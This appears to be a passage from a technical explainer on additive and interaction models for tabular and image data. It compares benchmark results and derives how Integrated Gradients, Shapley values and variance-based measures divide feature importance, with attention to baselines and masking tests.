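A model's order is the number of features in its largest term, regardless of how much that term contributes. A boosted-tree model might contain ten-feature terms that contribute almost nothing. Bordt and von Luxburg therefore measure a trained model's average degree of interaction. They split the model into components of every order and average the orders, weighting each component by its contribution.

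The average degree depends on the population, as the components do. In the earlier example of the product of two independent risk factors, the two main effects and the interaction all have contributions of size 0.25 if each factor occurs in half of the population. The average degree is then (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or about 1.33. If each factor occurs in 90% of the population, the interaction contributes much less on average and the degree falls to about 1.09.

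Bordt and von Luxburg found that models with more interaction were not always more accurate. A flexible model can have a high degree because it fits interactions to noise. Two other results are consistent with this. In Di Cecco's earlier experiment, penalising a network's interactions improved its predictions of wine quality. On COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, XGBoost predicted 66.4% of cases correctly, while an EBM without interactions predicted 68.3%.

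### Locally additive models

A pairwise model spreads the effect of one feature over a curve and several heat maps, and a reader has to add them up. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* proposes to replace the heat maps with extra curves. In its conditionally additive local model (CALM), a feature can have several curves, and simple conditions on the other features decide which one applies:

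$$F(x) = b + \sum_i f_i^{(r_i)}(x_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the region that the other features' values select for feature $i$. For bicycle rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m., the first contributes +246 rentals and the second −122. Training works as follows:

1. Train an accurate opaque model, XGBoost by default.
2. For each feature, measure how much its effect on this model's predictions varies from case to case. If the variation is large, look for conditions on other features that divide the cases into groups with more uniform effects. By default there are at most two successive splits, and therefore at most four curves.
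3. Keep only the sets of splits that make a sum of curves noticeably better at reproducing the opaque model's predictions.
4. Discard the opaque model and fit one curve per region to the real outcomes by boosting.

The conditions in a CALM still contain interactions. With two splits, a feature's contribution can depend on three features, so the CALM is an additive model of order 3 whose interactions have a restricted form.

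The restriction's effect on accuracy depends on the data. In one simulation, the signs of two features determined the shape of the third feature's curve. An EBM with only main effects explained 48% of the variance, an EBM with pairwise interactions explained 71%, and CALM explained 99%. In another simulation, where two features interacted smoothly, the EBM with pairwise interactions explained slightly more than CALM (97% against 96%), because CALM had to approximate a surface with a few separate curves.

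Real data mostly favoured the surfaces. The comparison counts a difference as a win only if it exceeds the variation between test splits:

| CALM compared with | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM, main effects only (24 datasets) | 11 | 13 | 0 |
| EBM with pairs, regression (14) | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| EBM with pairs, classification (10) | 0 | 7 | 3 |

On the bicycle data, CALM's error was 62.4, much closer to the 54.8 of the EBM with pairs than to the 100.2 of the EBM without them. On California house prices, CALM's error was 0.52, compared with 0.47 for the EBM with pairs and 0.55 for the EBM without them. CALM was less accurate than the EBM with pairs on both datasets, but it leaves readers less to study, with about eight extra curves per dataset instead of 14 or 15 heat maps.

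Allowing more splits improves accuracy. With up to six in succession, the error on the bicycle data fell to 48.7, lower than with pairs. But a feature can then have as many as 64 curves, which are hardly easier to read than a heat map.

The curves also need to be read with care, because a change in one feature can switch the curve that applies to another. In the bicycle model, moving from 6 to 7 a.m. also switches the curves for temperature and year, which adds 36 to 334 rentals on top of what the hour curve shows. Vertical lines on the plots mark such jumps.

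The division of credit between features is also not unique. An interaction makes the effects of both features vary, so the method usually finds splits for both and then keeps only one set. For the product of two risk factors, the model could credit the interaction to either factor by having two curves for that factor.

### Against the strongest current models

The comparisons so far used few opaque models, often with default settings. *TabArena* (2025) is a continually updated benchmark of 51 datasets that also includes carefully tuned models. It ranks methods with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. As *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains, a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. These were some of the results in June 2025, with each method tuned and several versions of it combined:

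| Method | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| XGBoost | 1,446 | 9.1% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,489 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,569 | 6.4% |

By these ratings, an EBM would beat LightGBM on about one dataset in five. The last column shows that its losses are usually modest. The best method for each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the EBM's, but also 8.3% lower than LightGBM's.

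Foundation models have since taken the lead. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), every method in TabArena's top ten is now either a foundation model or a system that automatically tunes and combines many models. The strongest version of TabPFN-3.5 beat RealMLP, the best conventional method, in 96% of comparisons. In *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a model rated 1,676 ranked only 11th of 99. Ratings shift as new methods join, but a model that far above the EBM's earlier rating would beat it about nine times in ten.

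Interactions account for only part of this lead, because foundation models also benefit from training on millions of synthetic tables. Cheng and colleagues raised their model's regression rating by 228 points when they changed only the synthetic data. The lead also depends on the kind of test. Prior Labs report that tuned neural networks still do best on very large tables, on data from a later period than the training data, and on data from new groups, such as a hospital the model has not seen.

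### Images

On photographs, additive models fall much further behind. Chen and colleagues tested their TPAM models on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, for which guessing gives 10%:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear additive model | 36.4% |
| SPAM, order 2 | 45.3% |
| T-TPAM, order 2 | 54.0% |
| Fully connected neural network | 59.6% |
| PT-TPAM, order 2, small patches | 65.8% |
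| MPT-TPAM, order 2, patches of several sizes | 66.2% |
| Best opaque model listed | 99.1% |

Some of these differences come from training and tuning rather than interactions. This accounts entirely for the nine points between SPAM and T-TPAM, which are equivalent models. Three of the order-1 models also scored differently (36.4%, 40.2% and 42.5%), although each computes only a weighted sum of the pixels.

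The patches add another 12 points. A gain is expected here because a pixel at a fixed position means little by itself. It may show a cat's ear in one photograph and the sky in the next, and moving the cat slightly changes which pixels show the ear. A main effect can only capture patterns such as a bright pixel in the top corner being more common in pictures of aeroplanes.

Pairs of pixels can capture contrasts, such as an edge between a light and a dark area. But a model with separate weights for every position has to learn the same edge again in each place it might appear. The patch models reuse their weights across the image, so they learn it once. Recognising an ear still requires many pixels together, which helps explain why even the best TPAM remains 33 points behind.

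Single pixels are more informative when objects always appear in about the same place. On MNIST, a set of centred handwritten digits, the linear model reached 92.6% accuracy and the best TPAM 98.7%, compared with 99.9% for the best opaque model.

Higher orders help somewhat. In another test, raising the order from 2 to 4 increased the patch model's accuracy from 65.4% to 69.0%. Chen and colleagues label these data as MNIST, but the scores fit CIFAR-10.

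Another solution is to give the additive model more meaningful features than pixels. In the bird experiments of Dubey and colleagues, a convolutional neural network first converted each photograph into attributes such as beak shape. An additive model using only the main effects of these attributes classified birds into 200 species with 76.3% accuracy, and a neural network given the same attributes reached 76.8%. The additive model's terms then refer to things a birdwatcher would recognise, but they don't explain how the first network derived the attributes from the photograph.

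## From contributions to an importance vector for one prediction

When an additive model has only main effects, its contributions already form an importance vector, with one number per feature. In a linear model of an image, these numbers are the products $w_ix_i$, and Chen and colleagues arrange them in the shape of the image to show which pixels count for or against a class. A model with interactions also has joint contributions, which belong to two or more features. Dubey and colleagues list these separately, so a SPAM's explanation contains both single features and pairs. But an image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs, far too many to list. Getting one number per feature requires a rule for dividing each joint contribution among its features.

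### Adding up the array

For a polynomial of degree 2, one can put the values $W_{ij}x_ix_j$ into a table with a row and a column for each feature. The earlier example with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $u = (2, 3)$ gives this table at $x = (1, 2)$:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| $x_2$ | 6 | 18 | 24 |

The squares contribute 2 and 18, each to its own feature. The interaction contributes 12, and the row sums split it equally between the two features because half of it is in each row. The three contributions add up to 32, the value of the whole term.

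A compressed model doesn't need to build the table, because the sum of a row simplifies:

$$\sum_j \lambda u_iu_j\,x_ix_j = \lambda\, u_ix_i\,\langle u, x\rangle$$

Products of $k$ factors fill an array with $k$ indices. Summing over all indices but one leaves $\lambda u_ix_i\langle u,x\rangle^{k-1}$. Adding this up over all degrees and terms gives the formula that Chen and colleagues state for both SPAM and TPAM:

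$$\text{importance}_i = \sum_k\sum_s \lambda_{ks}\,u_{ks,i}\,x_i\,\langle u_{ks}, x\rangle^{k-1}$$

Here $s$ counts the terms of degree $k$. The entries for all features add up to the score minus the constant $b$. This is because the sum of $u_ix_i$ over all features is $\langle u,x\rangle$, so each term contributes $\lambda\langle u,x\rangle^k$ to the total.

Chen and colleagues call the result for TPAM an importance tensor. It is an importance vector arranged in the shape of the input, with one number per pixel and colour channel. To draw a map, they usually add up each pixel's numbers across the channels. The array that the vector is computed from is an importance tensor in a different sense, because it has one entry for every combination of features.

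If the model takes roots of its inputs, as SPAM does, the formula must use the rescaled values, or the entries will not add up to the score. The neural variant uses the outputs $f_i(x_i)$ in place of $x_i$.

From degree 3 on, the division can be unequal. The product $x_1^2x_2$ occupies three cells of the cube, at positions (1,1,2), (1,2,1) and (2,1,1), with a third of the weight in each. Two of these cells have 1 as their first index and one has 2. At $x = (2, 3)$ the product is 12, so $x_1$ receives 8 and $x_2$ receives 4. In general, the formula divides a product in proportion to the exponents.

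### The same numbers from Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method for explaining neural networks that turns out to give the same vector. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of all features, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$. Along the way it adds up how steeply the score changes with each feature:

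$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

The entries add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Economists already knew the rule as the Aumann–Shapley method, which divides the cost of a project among the people who use it.

Now take a single term $\lambda\langle u,x\rangle^k$ and a baseline of zero. At the point $tx$, its derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $\lambda k u_i\,t^{k-1}\langle u,x\rangle^{k-1}$. Therefore

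$$IG_i = \lambda u_ix_i\langle u,x\rangle^{k-1}\int_0^1 k\,t^{k-1}\,dt = \lambda u_ix_i\langle u,x\rangle^{k-1},$$

because the integral is 1. Both methods handle a sum term by term, and the constant has no gradient, so they agree for the whole polynomial. They also agree if the model takes roots. The expression $kt^{k-1}$ then becomes 1, and its integral is still 1.

The SPAM and TPAM importances are therefore the Integrated Gradients of the score with a baseline of zero. This baseline is implicit in the formula, so any objection to a zero baseline also applies to the formula.

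Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, derive the general rule that Integrated Gradients divides a product among its features in proportion to their exponents. They also prove that, for functions with a convergent Taylor series, it is the only method that divides products this way, treats sums term by term and satisfies a continuity condition.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. To apply it to a prediction, one starts with all features absent, adds them one at a time and records how much each changes the score. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the score, taken over all orders in which the features can be added.

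In the earlier example, $x_1^2x_2$ equals 12 at (2, 3). If zero represents an absent feature, adding the first feature leaves the product at zero, and adding the second raises it to 12. Each feature is added after the other in half of the orders, so each receives an average of 6. The polynomial formula gives 8 to $x_1$ and 4 to $x_2$.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal division unsophisticated. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ at (2, 2), it gives each feature half of the credit, while Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101. The second split looks more sensible to anyone who knows the formula, but it depends on the exponents, which depend on how each feature is recorded. For example, the volume of a box with a square base is $x_1^2x_2$, where $x_1$ is the side of the base and $x_2$ is the height. For a side of 2 and a height of 3, Integrated Gradients gives 8 to the side and 4 to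 the height. If the dataset contains the area of the base instead of its side, the volume is the product of the two features, 4 and 3, and Integrated Gradients gives 6 to each. The Shapley values are 6 and 6 in both cases.

Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with Shapley values on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits $x_1$ with the full value of 1, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3). The Shapley values are one half for each input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective which answer to prefer.

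For polynomials of degree 2, splitting each product's contribution equally among its features gives the same result as splitting it in proportion to their exponents, because every product is either a square, which belongs to one feature, or contains two different features with equal exponents. The SPAM and TPAM importances of order 2 therefore equal the Shapley values for a zero baseline. The same holds for factorization machines of any degree, because they have no repeated factors.

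### What replaces an absent feature

Zero is only one way to represent an absent feature. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) distinguishes Shapley values that use a single baseline from those that average over baselines drawn from a distribution. A third option averages only over cases that share the values of the features present.

The choice changes the numbers even for the product of two risk factors. For a person with both factors, a baseline of zero gives each factor 0.5. Suppose instead that any factor not yet fixed is drawn at random from a population where each factor independently occurs in half of the people. With neither factor fixed, the average score is 0.25. Fixing one factor as present raises it to 0.5, and then fixing the other as well raises it to 1. Each factor therefore adds 0.25 when it is fixed first and 0.5 when it is fixed second, for an average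 of 0.375. The two values sum to 0.75, the difference between this person's score and the population's average.

Bordt and von Luxburg show how these values follow from the terms of an additive model:

$$\phi_i = f_i + \frac12\sum_j f_{ij} + \frac13\sum_{j<l} f_{ijl} + \dots$$

A feature receives its main effect, half of each pairwise interaction that includes it, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. In the population above, the main effect and the interaction are both 0.25 for this person, so the feature receives 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375.

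The formula works only with components that match the chosen way of representing absent features. Model C from the section on purification has the contributions −1, 0 and 2 for a person with both factors. Dividing the 2 equally would give the factors importances of 0 and 1, but doing the same for the equivalent model A gives each factor 0.5. For a zero baseline, the correct components are those in which an interaction is zero whenever one of its features is zero, as in model A. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that every function has exactly one such decomposition for a given baseline. When absent features take random values from the data, the alternating formula of functional ANOVA gives the correct components.

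Shapley values and Integrated Gradients avoid the problem because they depend only on the function, not on how it is written. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls this property implementation invariance and notes that some other popular methods for neural networks lack it.

### Explanations that keep some interactions

Higher-order versions of the Shapley value give a number to every set of up to $n$ features. Bordt and von Luxburg introduce one such family, the $n$-Shapley values, and prove that they recover the components of any additive model of order $n$. Two existing indices, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, do so as well. The proof requires one of two conditions:

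- Absent features take values from the data regardless of the values of the features that are present. The features themselves may then depend on each other in any way.
- The method averages over cases that share the present features' values, and the features are independent.

For $n = 1$, ordinary Shapley values therefore recover the centred curves of a model with only main effects. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this by training an EBM without interactions and applying Kernel SHAP, a common method for approximating Shapley values. For the feature they plot, the values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

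The guarantee applies to the output that the method explains. If that output is a probability, even a model with only main effects on the log-odds scale has interactions. In the earlier log-odds example, the second risk factor raised the probability by more than the first, although both added 1 to the score.

If the model has interactions of more than $n$ features, the explanation has to push them down into smaller sets, and the methods do this differently. Take the product of three features at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero and explanations that stop at pairs:

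| Method | Each single feature | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 |
| $n$-Shapley values, Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/9 | 2/9 |

Every row adds up to 1 over the three features and three pairs. Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients twice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that Integrated Hessians reports main effects even for a plain product of two features, and they propose a correction. In this example, the first explanation has no main effects, the second has negative ones, and the third has positive ones. None of them describes the function, which has a single three-way term.

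In principle, raising $n$ to the number of features solves this, but the estimates become unreliable. Bordt and von Luxburg tested a checkerboard pattern, a function with a single interaction among a chosen number of features. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but with up to a million samples they could only detect a seven-way interaction, not measure it. Small samples also produced estimates of lower-order effects that did not exist.

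### Training a model to give Shapley values

The number of evaluations needed to compute exact Shapley values for an arbitrary model grows exponentially with the number of features. Kernel SHAP instead fits one number per feature so that, for many sets of features, the sum of the set's numbers is close to the model's output when only those features are visible. It has to repeat this fit for every prediction, while FastSHAP trains a network that outputs the numbers for any input.

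InstaSHAP, the method of Enouen and Liu, replaces that network with an additive model. If $F(x; S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are visible, training minimises the average of

$$\Big(F(x; S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S} f_T(x_T)\Big)^2$$

over cases $x$ and random sets $S$. A component takes part only when all its features are visible. The sets follow the same distribution that Kernel SHAP uses, which favours very small and very large ones. After training, dividing each component equally among its features gives approximate Shapley values in a single pass. On synthetic data with ten features, these were consistently closer to the true values than FastSHAP's.

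Enouen and Liu also prove that Shapley values are a complete explanation only if the function has no interactions. They suggest a practical test: train an additive model with only main effects, and distrust Shapley values if it is much less accurate than the opaque model. They tried the test on three datasets:

| | Main effects only | With interactions | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals, variance left unexplained | 17.4% | 6.2% | 6.6% |
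| Type of forest cover, accuracy | 72.4% | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| 200 bird species from photographs, accuracy | 33.2% | 46.8% | 65.0% |

For the photographs, the model with only main effects sums a separate function of each patch, and the model with interactions uses blocks of 3 × 3 patches. Enouen and Liu conclude that Shapley values oversimplify what the network does with bird photographs.

Failing the test is good evidence of interactions, though a badly trained additive model could also fail. Passing it proves less, because Enouen and Liu represent absent features by averaging over cases that share the visible values. When features are correlated, this gives even a purely additive function the redundant interactions described earlier. For $F = x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.5, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is $1.25x_1 - 0.25x_2$. At (2, 0), the Shapley values are 2.5 and −0.5, although the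 model's own contributions are 2 and 0. An additive model would fit this function perfectly, so the function would pass the test. This example also shows why Bordt and von Luxburg need independence in their second condition.

### What one number per feature leaves out

Contributions can cancel when a rule adds them up. For $F = x_1x_2 - x_1x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, $x_1$ receives 0.5 from the first product and −0.5 from the second, so its importance is zero, while $x_2$ has 0.5 and $x_3$ has −0.5. Yet $x_1$ appears in both products, and if $x_3$ were 0, removing $x_1$ would lower the score from 1 to 0. A feature with zero importance can therefore still affect the model's output. The array with one entry per combination still contains the positive and negative values, so an analyst can detect the cancellation by adding up their absolute values instead.

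The vector also does not distinguish main effects from interactions. At (1, 1), the functions $x_1x_2$ and $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ both have a score of 1 and an importance of 0.5 for each feature. But setting one feature to zero lowers the product to 0 and the sum only to 0.5. If the features are a patient's two risk factors and the score is the excess risk, eliminating one factor would remove all of the excess risk under the product but only half under the sum.

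Comparing the vectors for many predictions recovers some of this information, which a single vector doesn't contain. In a model with only main effects, age has the same importance for everybody of the same age, provided that absent features take values from the data regardless of the other features' values. Bordt and von Luxburg plot a feature's Shapley values against the feature's value. If the points form a cloud instead of a curve, the feature interacts with others.

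### Where zero lies

Suppose a model predicts ice-cream sales as $x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ is the temperature in degrees Celsius and $x_2$ is 1 at weekends and 0 otherwise. On a Saturday at 20 °C, the prediction is 20, and the polynomial formula gives each feature 10. If we measure temperature in kelvin instead, the same model is $(x_1 - 273)\,x_2$, or $x_1x_2 - 273x_2$. The temperature is now 293, so the product term contributes 293, and each feature receives half of it, 146.5. The weekend feature also receives the −273 from the second term. The importances are now 146.5 for temperature and −126.5 for the weekend, although the prediction is still 20.

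The two vectors measure importance from different baselines, because zero degrees Celsius and zero kelvin are different temperatures. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that a change of units has no effect if the analyst converts the baseline along with the input. With a baseline of 273 K, the importances are 10 and 10 again. Averages over the data avoid the problem because they describe the same days in any unit. The SPAM and TPAM formula cannot correct for a change of baseline by itself, because it always measures from zero on the scale the model receives.

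A baseline of zero also gives no credit to absent features. For example, a person with only the first of the two risk factors has a score of 0, and both factors receive 0. If the baseline instead uses the averages from the population where half of people have each factor, the factors receive +0.125 and −0.375. These values reflect that the person's score is 0.25 below average, mainly because the second factor is missing.

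In images, the same thing happens to black pixels, whose value is usually zero. A handwritten 4 differs from a 9 partly by the gap at the top. If a TPAM receives black as zero, the pixels in the gap have zero importance, whatever their weights, because the formula multiplies by $x_i$. If a programmer first shifts the pixel values so that they average zero, black becomes negative and the pixels in the gap can have nonzero importance.

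Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and suggest a black image for object recognition. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn interpret a feature at its baseline value as absent. They add that some models may have no baseline with this meaning, and that these methods may be unsuitable for such models. A patient always has some age and blood pressure, for example, so the analyst has to choose a patient for comparison, such as an average one or a healthy one of the same age.

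Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey these choices and conclude that every method relies on assumptions. The common baselines they list include zeros, the average input, samples from the training data and blurred images. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose a checklist of ten items that researchers should report, including the baseline.

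### Testing importance maps by masking

Chen and colleagues tested whether TPAM's own maps explain its predictions better than those of two general methods. One was SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and the other was LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for altered copies of the input. They used 2,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset with pictures of clothing, and four measures:

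- Average drop is the percentage by which the class probability falls after masking the image with the map.
- Average increase is the percentage of images whose class probability is higher when a baseline image contains only the top 25% of pixels.
- Insertion adds pixels to a baseline image, most important first, and measures the area under the curve of the class probability.
- Deletion removes pixels in the same order and measures the same area, so a low value is better.

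| | TPAM's own map | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, average drop | 0.84% | 1.02% | 9.97% |
| MNIST, average increase | 67.95% | 64.73% | 23.04% |
| MNIST, insertion | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| MNIST, deletion | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Fashion-MNIST, average drop | 21.29% | 21.75% | 48.13% |
| Fashion-MNIST, average increase | 37.30% | 34.26% | 10.90% |
| Fashion-MNIST, insertion | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
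| Fashion-MNIST, deletion | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

TPAM's maps did much better than LIME's but only slightly better than SHAP's. Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage to taking the importances directly from TPAM's weights, without approximation. Approximation may explain LIME's poor results. It explains the small lead over SHAP less convincingly, because exact Shapley values with a zero baseline would be identical to TPAM's map for a model of order 2. The two methods may have used different baselines, which could also explain the lead.

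Masking tests can favour one baseline over another. Consider two white pixels in a linear model, both with the value 1. Pixel A has a weight of 1 and an average value of 0.9, while pixel B has a weight of 0.5 and an average value of 0.1. A contributes 1 and B contributes 0.5 when measured from zero, but they contribute 0.1 and 0.45 when measured from their averages. If a deletion test turns pixels black, starting with A lowers the model's score fastest, so the test favours the map with the zero baseline. If the test instead replaces pixels with their average values, starting with B lowers the score fastest, so it favours the map with the average baseline, even though both maps are exact for their own baselines.

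Chen and colleagues do not specify the baseline image for these measures. If it was black, the tests were biased toward TPAM's maps over those of any method that compares with average images, as SHAP commonly does. Repeating the tests with black, average and blurred baselines would show how much of TPAM's lead remains.

Sundararajan and colleagues object to masking more generally because a partly erased image can look unlike anything in the training data, which alone may lower the score. They found no empirical test that could separate this effect from errors of the model or of the explanation, so they argued from axioms instead. They consider the problem less serious for linear and logistic models. A TPAM of order 2 or higher has interactions between pixels, so erasing some pixels also changes the effects of the others.

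Chen and colleagues also used the formula to explain convolutional networks, by putting a TPAM on top of the network's internal feature maps. They measured the share of the resulting map's total that fell inside a box around the bird in each photograph. With the VGG-16 network, their basic version put 70.5% inside the box, about the same as six existing methods (70.6% to 72.1%). A second version, which multiplies the photograph by each feature map and subtracts the result for a blank image, reached 81.8%. This test assumes that a good explanation points at the object, but Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where the network also used the leaf.

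### More than two classes

With several classes, the model computes a separate score for each. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{F_c(x)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{F_{c'}(x)}}$$

SPAM and TPAM therefore have one importance vector per class, and each vector's entries add up to that class's score minus its constant. A positive entry raises the class's score, but the class's probability also depends on the other classes' scores.

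Suppose that classes A, B and C each have a probability of one third. A feature then contributes +1 to A's score, +2 to B's and nothing to C's. The probability of A falls from 33% to 24%, because B gains more. In general, if a feature adds $\delta_c$ to the score of each class $c$, the probability of A changes to

$$p_A^{\text{new}} = \frac{p_A\,e^{\delta_A}}{\sum_c p_c\,e^{\delta_c}}.$$

The outcome depends on the probabilities before the change. If A had started at 33%, B at 1% and C at 66%, the same three contributions would have raised A to 55%.

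The sign of a contribution is also partly arbitrary. Adding the same number to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the contributions +1, +2 and 0 are equivalent to −1, 0 and −2. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, show that adding the same function of a feature to every class's curve doesn't change any prediction. They plot six versions of a model with one feature and three classes, all with identical predictions. In one version all the curves rise, in another they all fall, and in a third they oscillate.

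They solve this by correcting the curves after training. For each feature, they add the same function to the curves of all the classes, chosen so that each curve rises where the probability of its class rises on average and falls where that probability falls. Among the functions that achieve this, they pick the one that makes the curves smoothest.

Zhang and colleagues applied the correction to data on all live births in the United States in 2011, with one class for survival, ten for specific causes of death and one for all other causes. Such a model is usually plotted with the survival curve set to zero. In that plot, the curves for all 11 causes of death fell as birthweight rose to 3,000 grams, and a medical expert asked why the risks did not differ more by cause. The curves were similar because they showed each risk relative to survival, which is much less likely for very small babies.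 After the correction, the risk of dying from respiratory distress was higher for babies with low birthweight, but the risk of dying in an accident was lower for the smallest babies.

The corrected curves match the average trend, so they can still be wrong for an individual. With the contributions +1, +2 and 0, class A became less likely in one of the cases above and more likely in the other, and no single curve can show both. Comparing two classes at a time avoids this problem. The difference between A's and B's contributions is −1 in both cases, and adding the same amount to every class's score does not change it. The feature therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by about 0.37. This comparison explains why the model favours one class over another, and it needs a separate importance vector for each rival class.

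## Importance over a whole dataset

To rank features for the model as a whole, analysts commonly average either the absolute values or the squares of each feature's contributions to many predictions. A plain average doesn't work because each component function averages zero over the data.

### Average size and variance

EBMs and NAMs use the mean absolute contribution. For a component function $f_S$ and $N$ cases, it is

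$$I_S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \big|f_S(x_S^{(t)})\big|.$$

If the age term in a model for yes/no outcomes has an importance of 0.4, age moves a person's predicted log-odds up or down by 0.4 on average.

*GAMI-Net* (2020) measures a term's importance by the variance of its component function. The term's importance ratio is this variance divided by the sum of all the terms' variances, and each main effect and each pair has its own ratio. Because a term's contributions average zero, the variance is the average of their squares, so large contributions count for more.

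The two measures can rank the same terms differently. Suppose one term raises the score by 0.3 for half of the patients and lowers it by 0.3 for the other half. A second term adds 5 for the 1% of patients who have a rare disease. After centring, it adds 4.95 for those patients and subtracts 0.05 for everyone else.

| | Mean absolute contribution | Variance | Highest minus lowest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
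| Common, small effect | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| Rare, large effect | 0.10 | 0.25 | 5.0 |

The rare disease hardly changes the typical patient's score, but it accounts for more of the spread in scores. The last column shows a third measure, which ignores how many people a term affects.

### Sobol indices

Variance shares come from sensitivity analysis, which studies how much each input of a system contributes to the variation in its output. When features are independent, the variances of the purified components add up to the variance of the score. Sobol indices use this to give each feature two numbers:

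$$\text{first-order}_i = \frac{V(f_i)}{V(F)}, \qquad \text{total}_i = \frac{\sum_{S \ni i} V(f_S)}{V(F)}$$

The first-order index is the share of the variance explained by a feature's main effect. The total index adds the shares from every interaction that includes the feature. *MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) describes the total index as the share of explained variance that a model loses without the feature. A large gap between the two indices means the feature acts mainly through interactions. The total indices can add up to more than 1 because each interaction counts in full for every feature in it.

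Sobol indices require independent features, but the features don't have to be uniformly distributed. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* notes that the decomposition also holds for other distributions. *GAMI-Net* lists both independence and uniformity as assumptions of Sobol indices when it distinguishes its ratio from them.

### Scores for the two risk factors

For the product of two independent risk factors, the measures give these results:

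| | Mean absolute: each main effect | Mean absolute: interaction | Variance share: each main effect | Variance share: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors at 50%, purified | 0.25 | 0.25 | 33% | 33% |
| Factors at 90%, purified | 0.162 | 0.032 | 47% | 5% |
| Factors at 50%, model A | 0 | 0.375 | 0% | 100% |

When 90% of people have each factor, the interaction is tiny for most people and makes up only 9% of the summed absolute values, even though the function is the same.

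The main effects are also less important in the second population, even though acquiring a factor raises the average score by 0.9 there and only by 0.5 in the first. Importance over a dataset depends on how much a feature varies as well as on how strong its effect is. If nearly everybody has a risk factor, it explains few of the differences between people, however harmful it is.

The last row uses the unpurified model A, which has no main effects, after centring its interaction. Both factors score zero, and the pair gets the entire score. The equivalent model C gives scores of 0.5 to the first factor, 0 to the second and 0.75 to the pair, although the function is symmetric in the two factors. Lengerich and colleagues found the same problem with numerical features. For independent, normally distributed features, the interaction in $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ explains a third of the variance after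 purification, but all of it in the unpurified form $(x_1+1)(x_2+1) - 1$. Importance scores are therefore only comparable between models if the terms are purified.

### Interactions as separate rows

According to the current documentation, InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* returns one importance per term. The default is the term's mean absolute contribution over the training data. The alternative, "min_max", is the difference between the term's highest and lowest values. By default, the number of feature pairs in the model is 0.9 times the number of features.

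InterpretML's *Group Importances* shows the output for a diabetes dataset with ten features, and therefore nine pairs. Some of the rows are:

| Term | Mean absolute | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 17.3 | 99.2 |
| Blood measurement s5 | 17.1 | 63.6 |
| Blood pressure | 11.4 | 70.3 |
| Sex | 10.4 | 20.8 |
| Blood measurement s1 | 1.5 | 13.6 |
| s5 and s6 together | 0.9 | 11.1 |

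Sex ranks fourth by mean absolute contribution but seventh by range. It has just two values, so its contribution is similar in size for everybody and never extreme.

A feature's own row shows only its main effect, so a feature that affects predictions mainly through pairs with other features can look unimportant. *The most important features in generalized additive models* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with exclusive-or, where both features score zero and the pair has all the importance. The summary chart shows only the 15 highest-scoring terms, which makes such cases easier to miss.

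One remedy is to split each pair's contribution equally between its two features for every prediction, as Shapley values do, and then average the absolute values. For an exclusive-or with balanced, independent features, the pair contributes +0.5 or −0.5, so each feature would score 0.25 instead of zero. In the diabetes model, the split would change little. The largest possible proportional increase is for s1, which would rise from 1.5 to at most 2.1 and still rank last.

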